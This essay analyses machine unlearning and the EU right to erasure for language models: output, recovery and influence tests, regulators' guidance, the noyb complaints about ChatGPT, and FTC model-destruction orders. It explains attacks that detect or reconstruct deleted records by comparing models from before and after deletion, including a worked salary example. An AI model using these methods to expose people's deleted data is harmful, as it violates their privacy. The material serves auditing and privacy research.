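If she wants the model to stop giving her address, asking the company to delete one page is not enough. She could ask it to delete every training text that contains the address. A search for her name next to "12 Mill Lane" would find the first two documents, and retraining without them would lower the rate to 30% in the example. But the search would miss the news story, which gives no house number, and the directory, which does not mention her.

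To go further, someone has to decide whether the request also covers facts that only imply the address. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. In the woman's case, the company would have to decide whether to delete the bakery's directory entry, which is accurate, useful to customers and not about her.

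She could instead ask that the chatbot never tell anyone where she lives, whatever the source. This request for output suppression would cover the inference from the bakery, though a filter would need to store her address. An auditor would check for suppression with output and recovery tests, because a reference model that gives the address 30% of the time is no longer the right standard. She may well want both, but the company could satisfy either request without the other.

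### Subtracting one model from another

Retraining also creates a second release. Comparing the two models is like subtracting the office's table without the firm from its table with the firm, which exposed the firm's 998.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, tested whether an attacker with a copy of a record could tell if it had been in a model's training data and then deleted. They trained each model to sort records into categories, using 5,000 records, then retrained it from scratch without one of them. The attacker submits the record to both the original and the retrained model and compares the probabilities they give to each category. To learn how a deletion changes these probabilities, the attacker first trains similar models on other data and deletes records from those.

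The table shows the AUC for some of these models (0.5 means guessing). The middle column is for an ordinary membership test that uses only the original model:

| Data and type of model | Original model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Adult (income data), decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs), large neural network | 0.630 | 0.881 |
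| MNIST (handwritten digits), small neural network | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| Adult (income data), small neural network | 0.503 | 0.506 |

In the first two rows, an attacker with only the original model could do no better than guess, so the deletion itself created the risk. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on the records of patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns that person's diagnosis. The last two rows show that the attack does not always work. Chen and colleagues also did not test language models.

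Deleting records in batches offers some protection, because each person's effect is mixed with the others'. For logistic regression on Insta-NY, the attack's AUC fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 when ten of the 5,000 records were deleted together. Showing users only the chosen category, without probabilities, brought the AUC close to 0.5. Training with differential privacy did too, though this reduced accuracy somewhat. A chatbot that returns only text also hides its probabilities, but Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to estimate hidden probabilities by asking repeatedly.

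*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds that deleting one person's record can also make it easier to detect that other people's records were used in training. The study tested five unlearning methods on six datasets, using an attack that sorts records into deleted, retained and never used. People who did not ask for deletion became only slightly more exposed, and the AUC for their records stayed below 0.6.

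### Recovering the record itself

With simple models, an attacker can calculate a deleted record's contents as well as recognise the record. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this calculation using the weights from before and after retraining.

Suppose an employer fits a straight line to the pay of four employees and publishes the formula. One of them asks for deletion, and the employer fits the line again to the other three. Pay is in thousands of euros:

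| | Formula |
|---|---|
| Before | pay = 17.6 + 3.8 × years of service |
| After | pay = 20 + 2 × years of service |

Going from the second formula to the first adds 1.8 to the slope and subtracts 2.4 from the starting pay. Suppose the attacker also knows that the four employees' years of service add up to 12 and that the squares of those years add up to 56. Two sums are then enough:

56 × 1.8 − 12 × 2.4 = 72

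12 × 1.8 − 4 × 2.4 = 12

Dividing 72 by 12 gives the deleted employee's years of service, 6. The new formula predicts pay of 20 + 2 × 6 = 32 for this employee, whose actual pay was 12 higher. The employee therefore earned 32 + 12 = 44 thousand euros, which can't be worked out from either formula alone.

In general,

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = αx

where β⁺ and β⁻ are the model's weights before and after deletion, x is the list of inputs in the deleted record, and α is a single number. C is a grid of sums over the whole dataset, such as the 56, 12 and 4 in the example. One of the inputs is always 1, to allow for the starting pay, so dividing by its entry removes α. An attacker will rarely know C exactly, but can estimate it from public data about similar people.

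Bertran and colleagues report near-perfect reconstruction of deleted records for linear regression, including models on which ordinary membership tests did little better than guessing. For other models, they approximate the deleted record's gradient from the change in the weights, then reconstruct the record from that gradient. They recovered recognisable images this way from simple image classifiers. They retrained every model in full, so the attack does not depend on imperfect deletion. It does require the weights from before and after the deletion, and in these experiments the two models' training data differed by only one record.

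The formula would probably not work on a language model, because the random variation between training runs could easily hide the effect of one email. Attackers can still use the two models in other ways. Wu and Pang (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, extract deleted data by using signals from the old language model to guide the text that the retrained one generates. They also demonstrate the attack on simulated medical diagnoses. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) presents two attacks on unlearned language models. One compares replies before and after unlearning to infer whether a text was deleted, and the other uses the weights to reconstruct the text.

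Someone who has the old language model can ask it for the woman's phone number directly, but it may produce thousands of real and invented numbers. Comparing the old model with the new one helps show which of those numbers somebody wanted removed.

### Traces in a single language model

A retrained model contains no sign of what the company left out, so the attacker also needs the old model to identify it. Approximate unlearning methods can leave traces that the attacker can find using only the new model. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, looked for such traces in 258 unlearned language models and identified the deleted item with up to 99% accuracy.

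Another version of the paper, *FUMA* by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, describes the test in detail. The researchers made each copy of Llama 2 7B unlearn one question and its answer, using gradient ascent on that pair and ordinary training on retained ones. The attacker then received five questions and had to find the deleted one:

| What the attacker used | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 20% |
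| The model's answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5% |
| Loss on each question | 19.8% |
| Change in loss from the old model | 49.3% |
| Size of each question's gradient | 40.5% |
| Gradient in the add-on relative to the other layers | 99% |

The model's replies revealed almost nothing. The strongest attack used the small add-on that holds the changes made by unlearning. The deleted question produced an unusually large gradient in this add-on compared with the rest of the network. With 1,000 candidate questions, the attack picked the right one 98% of the time. In another test, it narrowed 2,878 questions to three likely topics, then found the deleted question in 90% of cases.

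These figures probably overstate the risk in practice. The models went through the deleted pair 600 times, and a company could merge the add-on into the other weights before releasing the model. Using only the gradients outside the add-on lowered the success rate to 32.7%. Someone with only chat access would have to rely on the model's replies.

Deleting more material does not necessarily make each deletion harder to detect. Chen and colleagues found that deleting records in batches hid individual records in retrained models. Mou and colleagues found the opposite for gradient ascent, where the attack picked out deleted questions by a much wider margin after the deletion of 20 pairs on the same topic than after the deletion of one. They also describe a tradeoff in which stronger training against a fact makes the model less likely to state it but leaves a clearer trace of the deletion. As a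 possible remedy, they suggest training the model on plausible alternatives so that it becomes uncertain about the fact.

### How often a flagged record was really deleted

Gulati and Wunder's audit found that no approximate method they tested met all its criteria. They also measured how well someone with both the original model and the retrained one could pick out deleted records. Because they used retrained models, any signal came from exact removal. Their first detector calculated how much the loss on each record in the original fine-tuning data had risen between the two models. The second checked whether the record's gradient pointed in the direction the weights had moved.

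Both detectors ranked the records almost perfectly, with an AUC between 0.9936 and 0.9999 across the two text collections and two language models. But the researchers had deleted 200 of 1,000 records, a far larger share than real requests usually concern. They therefore projected the precision, which is the share of flagged records that were really deleted, for one deleted record per 100 retained. Precision fell to between 0.365 and 0.793.

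The fall follows from a short formula. If π is the share of records that were deleted, t the share of deleted records that the detector flags, and f the share of retained records that it flags by mistake, then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose the detector flags 200 records, of which 194 are among the 200 deleted and six are among 800 retained. Then t is 0.97, f is 0.0075, and 97% of the flags are correct. With one deleted record per 100 retained, the same rates would make only 56% of the flags correct. This assumes that t and f stay the same when deletions are rare, which Gulati and Wunder did not test.

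A precision of 0.365 is too low for compiling a reliable list of everyone who requested deletion, but it is still a serious exposure for a person on that list. Before the comparison, the chance that a given record had been deleted was about 1%. If the detector flags the record, that chance rises to at least 36.5%. An attacker targeting a particular woman may also start with a stronger suspicion. If the attacker already thinks there is a 50% chance that she requested deletion, a flag at the rates in the example raises the probability to 99%.

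Gulati and Wunder treat access to both the old and current models as reserved for an authorised auditor, since an ordinary chatbot user has only the current one. They add that the same access would let an insider with a list of candidate records learn who had requested deletion. Access is easier when a model's weights are published, because anyone who downloaded the old version can keep it. Even without the weights, a user can save the old model's replies.

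### Two aims of deletion

Cohen and colleagues distinguish two possible aims of a deletion rule. The first, which they call deletion-as-confidentiality, comes from a 2020 definition by Garg and co-authors. It requires that once a company has deleted a woman's data, nobody can tell whether she asked for deletion or never dealt with the company. This must hold even for someone who can examine the company's remaining data and everything other people have ever seen, including what they saw before she asked.

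This rule is demanding. A private file store can meet it because nobody else sees a user's files, but a public bulletin board can't once other people have read her posts. To comply, the board would have had to keep the posts secret from the start, in case she later asked for deletion.

The second aim is deletion-as-control, the rule that lets the company use her data freely until she objects. To test whether its systems still depend on the data afterwards, imagine running the company's system twice:

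1. In the first run, everyone takes part, and the woman then asks for deletion. The company processes the request and is left with some final state, which includes all its stored data and models.
2. In the second run, she never appears. Everyone else sends exactly the same messages as before, even those that quote her.

The system passes if the second run could have ended in the same state with different random numbers, and those numbers are about as likely as the ones an honest run would draw. Cohen and colleagues define "about as likely" with the same ε and δ as approximate unlearning. They describe the second run as a plausible explanation of the company's state that does not involve her.

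The two aims give different answers for the cases in this section:

| | Confidentiality | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletin board that deletes her posts | Not met, because others have read them | Met, even if others' copies stay |
| Model retrained after outsiders used the old one | Not met, because the two models together can reveal her | Met |
| Model trained with differential privacy and never updated | Approximately met | Approximately met |

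Neither aim helps with the news story about the bakery, because a journalist wrote it and both rules compare the company's system with one that still includes other people's texts.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule also doesn't account for how much effort a search takes. After a European court ruling, Google removes certain results from searches for a person's name but not from other searches. This protects people from casual searchers, though a determined one can still find the page, and neither aim includes such partial protection.

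### Meeting a request by ignoring it

The statistical office's noisy total shows why the company in the last row of the table can ignore the woman's request. The true total was 56,600. Suppose the office added noise of 400 and published 57,000, and the firm then asks the office to delete its record. Without the firm, the total would have been 55,602, and noise of 1,398 would have produced the same 57,000. With noise of scale 1,000, the likelihoods of these two noise values differ by a factor of at most 2.713. The published figure could therefore plausibly have arisen without the firm's data, so the office can leave it in place.

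The office must still delete the firm's record and the noise it drew, because anyone who knew the 400 could recover the original total. Likewise, a company that keeps her emails for its next model cannot claim to have met the rule by ignoring her.

Thudi and colleagues reject definitions that let a company claim to have unlearned a record without doing anything. Cohen and colleagues disagree because if one person has almost no influence on a model, there is almost nothing to remove. This argument holds for one person but weakens for groups, because the limit on influence loosens as the group grows. If everyone in the training data asked for deletion, the company could keep a model that works as well as before, whereas the usual definition of unlearning would require it to replace the model with one trained on nothing.

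Cohen and colleagues accept that this is the wrong result when a company never had a right to the data. In a 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum, the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement, which is meant to take away what a company gained from such data. Cohen and colleagues say that differential privacy should not shield a company from this remedy.

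For a woman who mainly wants secrecy, a company that trained its model with differential privacy and ignores her deletion request may serve her better than one that retrains without her emails. Differential privacy already limited what the model could reveal about her, and without a retrained model, nobody can compare the two versions to learn more. But if she objects to the company profiting from her emails, she gets very little, because the model stays in use unchanged.

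Even the first woman should ask what counts as one record under the guarantee. Suppose the company limits the influence of each training text to ε = 0.1, and she wrote 300 of the emails. For all 300 together, the limit is ε = 30, which allows an outcome to be up to about ten trillion times as likely with her emails as without them. To protect her as a person, the company would have had to treat all her emails as a single record before it started training.

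## Which test a deletion claim calls for

In April 2024 the Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. He had asked OpenAI to stop the chatbot from stating the date, and the company replied that this was impossible. According to noyb, OpenAI could only "hide" the date at the final output stage. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) also reports that the company could not say where its data came from or what ChatGPT stored about individual people.

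### False statements about real people

Removing Schrems's records would not have solved his problem. If OpenAI had retrained the model without any text about him, the new model could still have guessed at his date of birth. A 30-year range contains about 11,000 dates, so a guess within it would almost always be wrong. The model would still pass an influence test, because a reference model guesses too. Schrems needed an output test that prompts the model for the date in many ways and counts every wrong answer, because a filter that blocks one false date does not block the others.

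The complaint that noyb filed in Norway in March 2025 concerns a worse falsehood. A man with no public role asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. He has never faced a criminal charge. But according to noyb (2025), the reply correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, and the age gap it gave between the boys was close to the real one.

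An output test can show whether the model still tells the murder story, but not whether it learned the true details from texts about him or guessed them. His home town is Trondheim, one of Norway's largest cities, so a model that had never seen his name might sometimes guess it. To tell whether the model was guessing, an auditor would have to check how often reference models trained without his records also name Trondheim. The complaint relies on the rule that personal data must be accurate. It asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and "fine-tune" the model until its answers about him are correct, but it does not ask for a comparison with reference models.

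OpenAI had meanwhile released a version of ChatGPT that searches the web, which noyb accepts may make the story less likely to return. A search can supply the right answer without any change to the weights, so an auditor testing the model itself has to switch search off. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports noyb's argument that the false claim may remain in the training data. That seems doubtful if the model made the story up, because the training data may never have contained it.

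Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had become the lead authority for the Norwegian complaint by June 2025, according to noyb's case log. Jansen notes in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the DPC was still handling it in October 2026. The outcome of the Austrian complaint is unclear.

### What the right to erasure covers

Both complaints rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Under the right to erasure in Article 17, a company must erase a person's data without undue delay if, for example, it no longer needs the data, it processed the data unlawfully, the person withdraws the consent on which it relied, or the person objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

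The GDPR does not define erasure, and Article 17 does not mention AI models. If a model's weights contain the woman's data, the company presumably has to remove it from them. Otherwise, it only has to erase the data from the training files. The company's duty therefore depends on when a model "contains" personal data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addressed this in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. A model counts as anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model or obtain such data by asking it questions. The company must consider every means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Even if the woman's emails influenced the model considerably, it can still be anonymous under this standard, provided that nobody can get anything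 about her out of it.

The opinion also covers companies that train a model unlawfully and then make it anonymous. The GDPR no longer applies to the use of such a model, so the earlier breach does not make that use unlawful. Regulators can still act against the breach, and in serious cases they can order the company to erase the model. If they do not, making the model anonymous does not help a woman who objects to the company profiting from her emails.

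Recovery tests have no stopping point of their own, but an auditor can use the words "reasonably likely" to set one. In draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB (2026) lists what to consider, including the cost and time of an attack, restrictions on access, and technology that is available or foreseeable. The chance of success must be insignificant in reality, but it need not be zero. The same data can be anonymous for one party and personal for another. This matters for methods such as negative preference optimisation, whose effect a little further training can reverse. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can do that training cheaply, but someone who can only chat with the model cannot.

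Under the draft, a ban in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition, so a company that publishes its weights cannot rely on a licence that forbids users to extract personal data. The EDPB also recommends repeating the assessment from time to time because attacks improve. If a model passed a recovery test in 2024, that is weak evidence that it would withstand the attacks of 2026.

### The regulators' own comparison with and without a record

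The anonymisation draft also contains something close to an influence test, which checks whether an inference about a person comes from that person's data or from general knowledge. Ideally, someone traces how the inference works. If automated processing is too opaque for that, the EDPB suggests producing the release twice, once from all the data and once without the person's records. If only the first release supports the inference, the inference relies on those records.

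Dwork introduced this comparison for published statistics. In one of the draft's examples, which closely resembles the smoker outside the study, a bank uses anonymised data on old loans to predict that a new applicant will fail to repay. The applicant was never in the data, so the prediction does not make the old loan data personal.

The draft defines a record as all the values known to relate to one individual, which is broader than the forget set in most experiments. For the woman in Mill Lane, the record would include her own page, the archived copy, the news story and the club newsletter. Only the business directory, which does not mention her, would clearly stay. A model trained on the directory alone has nothing to connect her with the bakery. The comparison would therefore show that the model's ability to give her address depends on her records, even though deleting only her own page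 made little difference.

However, the regulators propose this comparison for deciding whether data are anonymous, and they expressly give no guidance on laws that require a company to erase the original data. The comparison also requires a second training run, which is expensive for a large model.

### Filters now, unlearning later

A second draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), deals directly with language models. The EDPB concedes that nobody can easily delete personal data from a trained model with current technology. It adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and consulted on it until 30 October.

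The most detailed requirements concern special categories of data, such as data on health, ethnic origin and political opinions. A company that collects such data by accident must delete them from its datasets as soon as it identifies them. It must also make the model resistant to extraction attacks, test it, and filter and keep monitoring its output. If sensitive data still appear, the company must act immediately, for instance by strengthening the filter. In the longer term it should consider unlearning. The EDPB adds that unlearning may become an alternative to filters or retraining if it "can guarantee deletion of specific data from a model".

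The draft does not explain how a company would demonstrate that guarantee. The weights alone are not enough, so the company would also need evidence of how it carried out the unlearning. These requirements do not apply to a home address or a phone number, which are not special-category data. For ordinary personal data, measures against memorisation are among the steps that can help a company justify scraping it.

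The woman's request could also fail before anyone looks at the model. If a company has no need to identify the people in its data, it does not have to gather more information just to find them. The rights in Articles 15 to 20, including erasure, then apply only if she supplies information that identifies her, such as an email address.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), an article on a law firm's blog, argues that output filters do not reduce the intrusion because the data stay in the weights. This is right for someone who objects to the use of her data, but a filter does help someone who fears that a stranger will use the model to find her home. The article also criticises the regulators for borrowing from a court ruling on search engines. It argues that search engines have some leeway with sensitive data because they can remove a result on request, and anyone can verify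 the removal.

That contrast is less sharp than it seems, because a search engine that removes a link also hides the page without deleting it. But the search engine can do this reliably. Anyone can search for the name and see that the link is gone, whereas a chatbot's reply depends on how the question is worded and can change from one attempt to the next.

### What the Irish regulator has accepted

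The Irish Data Protection Commission supervises many of the large technology companies in Europe, so its practice matters more than that of most regulators. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes how it closed one complaint against OpenAI. In June 2023, a person asked the company for a copy of all their personal data used in training. OpenAI eventually replied that its training data was not indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything about someone. It had searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing.

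The complainant also objected to the use of their data for training. OpenAI promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The complainant did not respond to the DPC's last letter, and the DPC treated the matter as resolved. There is no mention in the record of a change to existing models or a test of future ones. If OpenAI keeps its promise, later models will come closer to what the complainant wanted than they could with any output filter. But searching the training data for an email address would miss a text like the news story about the bakery.

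In September 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, puts the number of products and services at around 180 and says 72% of the supervisors' decisions involved transparency. The summary in the DPC's *DPC AI Insights Report* also stresses the legal basis for training. The report's chapter on AI technologies has a heading for the right to object but none for erasure.

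The DPC's latest intervention again concerns training data. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that AI agents could read in users' accounts. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), they have committed not to. The DPC says it will work to ensure that they honour this commitment. An auditor could help by planting invented messages in test accounts and checking whether they influence later models.

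### Changes under the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under one of them, a company that finds special categories of data in a model would have to remove the data. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company could instead suppress the data in the model's output and keep them from third parties.

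Another proposed amendment concerns companies' right to train on personal data. noyb's *AI*, an article from September 2026, describes a leaked draft by the Irish Presidency of the Council, where member states negotiate. In noyb's reading, the draft would automatically give companies an overriding "legitimate interest" in using personal data for AI. noyb's account is not neutral, since it campaigns against the proposal, which was then still before the Council. If that reading is correct, fewer people could demand erasure, because one ground in Article 17 applies only if the company has no overriding reason to continue using the data.

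### Destroyed models and California's definition

American regulators have sometimes removed a record's influence by making a company delete the whole model. In a 2021 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum to delete certain photos and the face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. A 2023 settlement required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete algorithms developed from images of its customers.

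Orders to destroy a model make reference models unnecessary, since a destroyed model cannot depend on anybody's record. The auditor only has to check that the company has destroyed every copy and has not trained its next model from the old weights. Destruction makes sense when a company had no right to a large part of its data, but it would be disproportionate when one woman among millions asks for the deletion of her emails.

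California took a different approach in 2024, when it amended its consumer privacy law to make clear that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This definition presumably covers a model that reveals her number only in reply to an unusual prompt, but not one that trained on her emails and cannot output anything about her. The state's rules also let a business meet a deletion request by aggregating the information, as a statistical office does when it keeps a firm in its totals. The law excludes much publicly available information, so it may not help people whose data came from public web pages.

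The following table shows which properties of a model or its output these laws and decisions address:

| | Output | Recoverability | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 17 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Opinion 28/2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Draft on anonymisation | Yes | Yes | Only to decide whether data are anonymous |
| Draft on scraping | Yes | Yes | Only if unlearning can one day guarantee deletion |
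| Irish resolution with OpenAI | No | No | Future models only |
| FTC orders | No | No | Yes, by destroying the model |
| California's definition | Yes | Probably | No |

### The case for testing influence

None of these laws and decisions requires an influence test when someone makes an ordinary deletion request. The argument for one starts from what the company claims to have done:

1. An audit should test the claim that the company makes.
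2. A company that claims to have deleted a person's data from a model is claiming that the model no longer depends on those data.
3. Whether a model depends on a record is a matter of how it compares with models that the same procedure produces without the record.
4. A model can pass output tests and recovery tests while still depending on the record.
5. Passing those tests therefore does not establish that the company has deleted the data from the model.
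6. An audit of that claim should therefore test influence.

The fourth premise has the most evidence, including the experiments in which brief training or a different choice of characters brought deleted values back. The second is easier to dispute, because a company might reply that by "deleted" it only meant that the chatbot no longer gives out the address. But most people who read that a company has deleted their data from a model would take it to mean more, and the company is free to choose a weaker word.

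An influence test can miss things too, because a model may resemble the reference models on every statistic the auditor chose but differ on another. An auditor assessing a claim of complete removal therefore also needs evidence about the training process.

### Whether keeping the secret is enough

Many people who ask for deletion probably want to keep others from finding out where they live, and don't care about the weights. From their point of view, an influence test measures the wrong thing at great expense. A retrained model would pass even if it still gave the woman's address because a news story and a directory reveal it, while a model that reliably refuses to give the address would fail because a reference model would not refuse. Someone with this view could add that one person's emails hardly change a large model except by teaching it a few private facts, so no important effect of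 the emails remains once nobody can extract those facts.

This objection is right about what such a person needs, and if a company promises only to keep her address out of its model's replies, an audit should test that promise. But the promise is hard to verify if it means *never*. A model that reveals the address 0.3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of giving 1,000 harmless replies in a row, so an auditor who sees 1,000 harmless replies cannot confidently rule out a rate just below 0.3%. At that rate, about six of the next 2,000 people to ask would get the address. This calculation also assumes that they ask the same kinds of questions as the auditor, so it does not cover someone who rewords the question, trains the model further or invents a new attack.

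Removing a record's influence would also protect against those attacks. If the company's model is the one it would have had without her emails, no attack on that model can extract a fact that only her emails contained, except by a lucky guess. A person who cares only about secrecy can therefore have good reason to want removal, although it does not protect facts that other texts contain or stop someone who kept the old model from extracting them.

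The objection also depends on disclosure being the only harm. Under Article 17, a person can demand erasure if a company used her data unlawfully, or if she withdraws the consent on which it relied, without showing that anyone would ever have seen the data. A person who never agreed to help build a commercial product has the same complaint whether or not the product can output her phone number. Cohen and colleagues' deletion-as-control is meant to address this kind of complaint, although it allows the data a small remaining influence.

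So the objection limits the argument without defeating it. An auditor does not have to test influence after every request, but a company that has evidence only of refusals should not claim to have deleted anything from its model. The table shows what each claim requires:

| The company's claim | Test | Access the auditor needs | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It will not say it" | Output test with reworded, indirect and repeated questions | The system as customers use it, including its filters | No disclosures in a stated number of attempts, and the highest rate of disclosure that this leaves plausible |
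| "It cannot be recovered" | Recovery test that includes restricted answers, internal signals and further training, with the same attacks on a reference model | The weights, without filters or added prompts, and a reference model | No more recovered than from the reference model, with a list of the attacks and the computing power used |
| "It is as if never used" | Influence test on individual records, and an audit of the training process | The weights, reference models or planted records, training files, checkpoints, batches and code | No larger difference from the reference models than they show among themselves, and a verified training run on data without the record or known copies of it |
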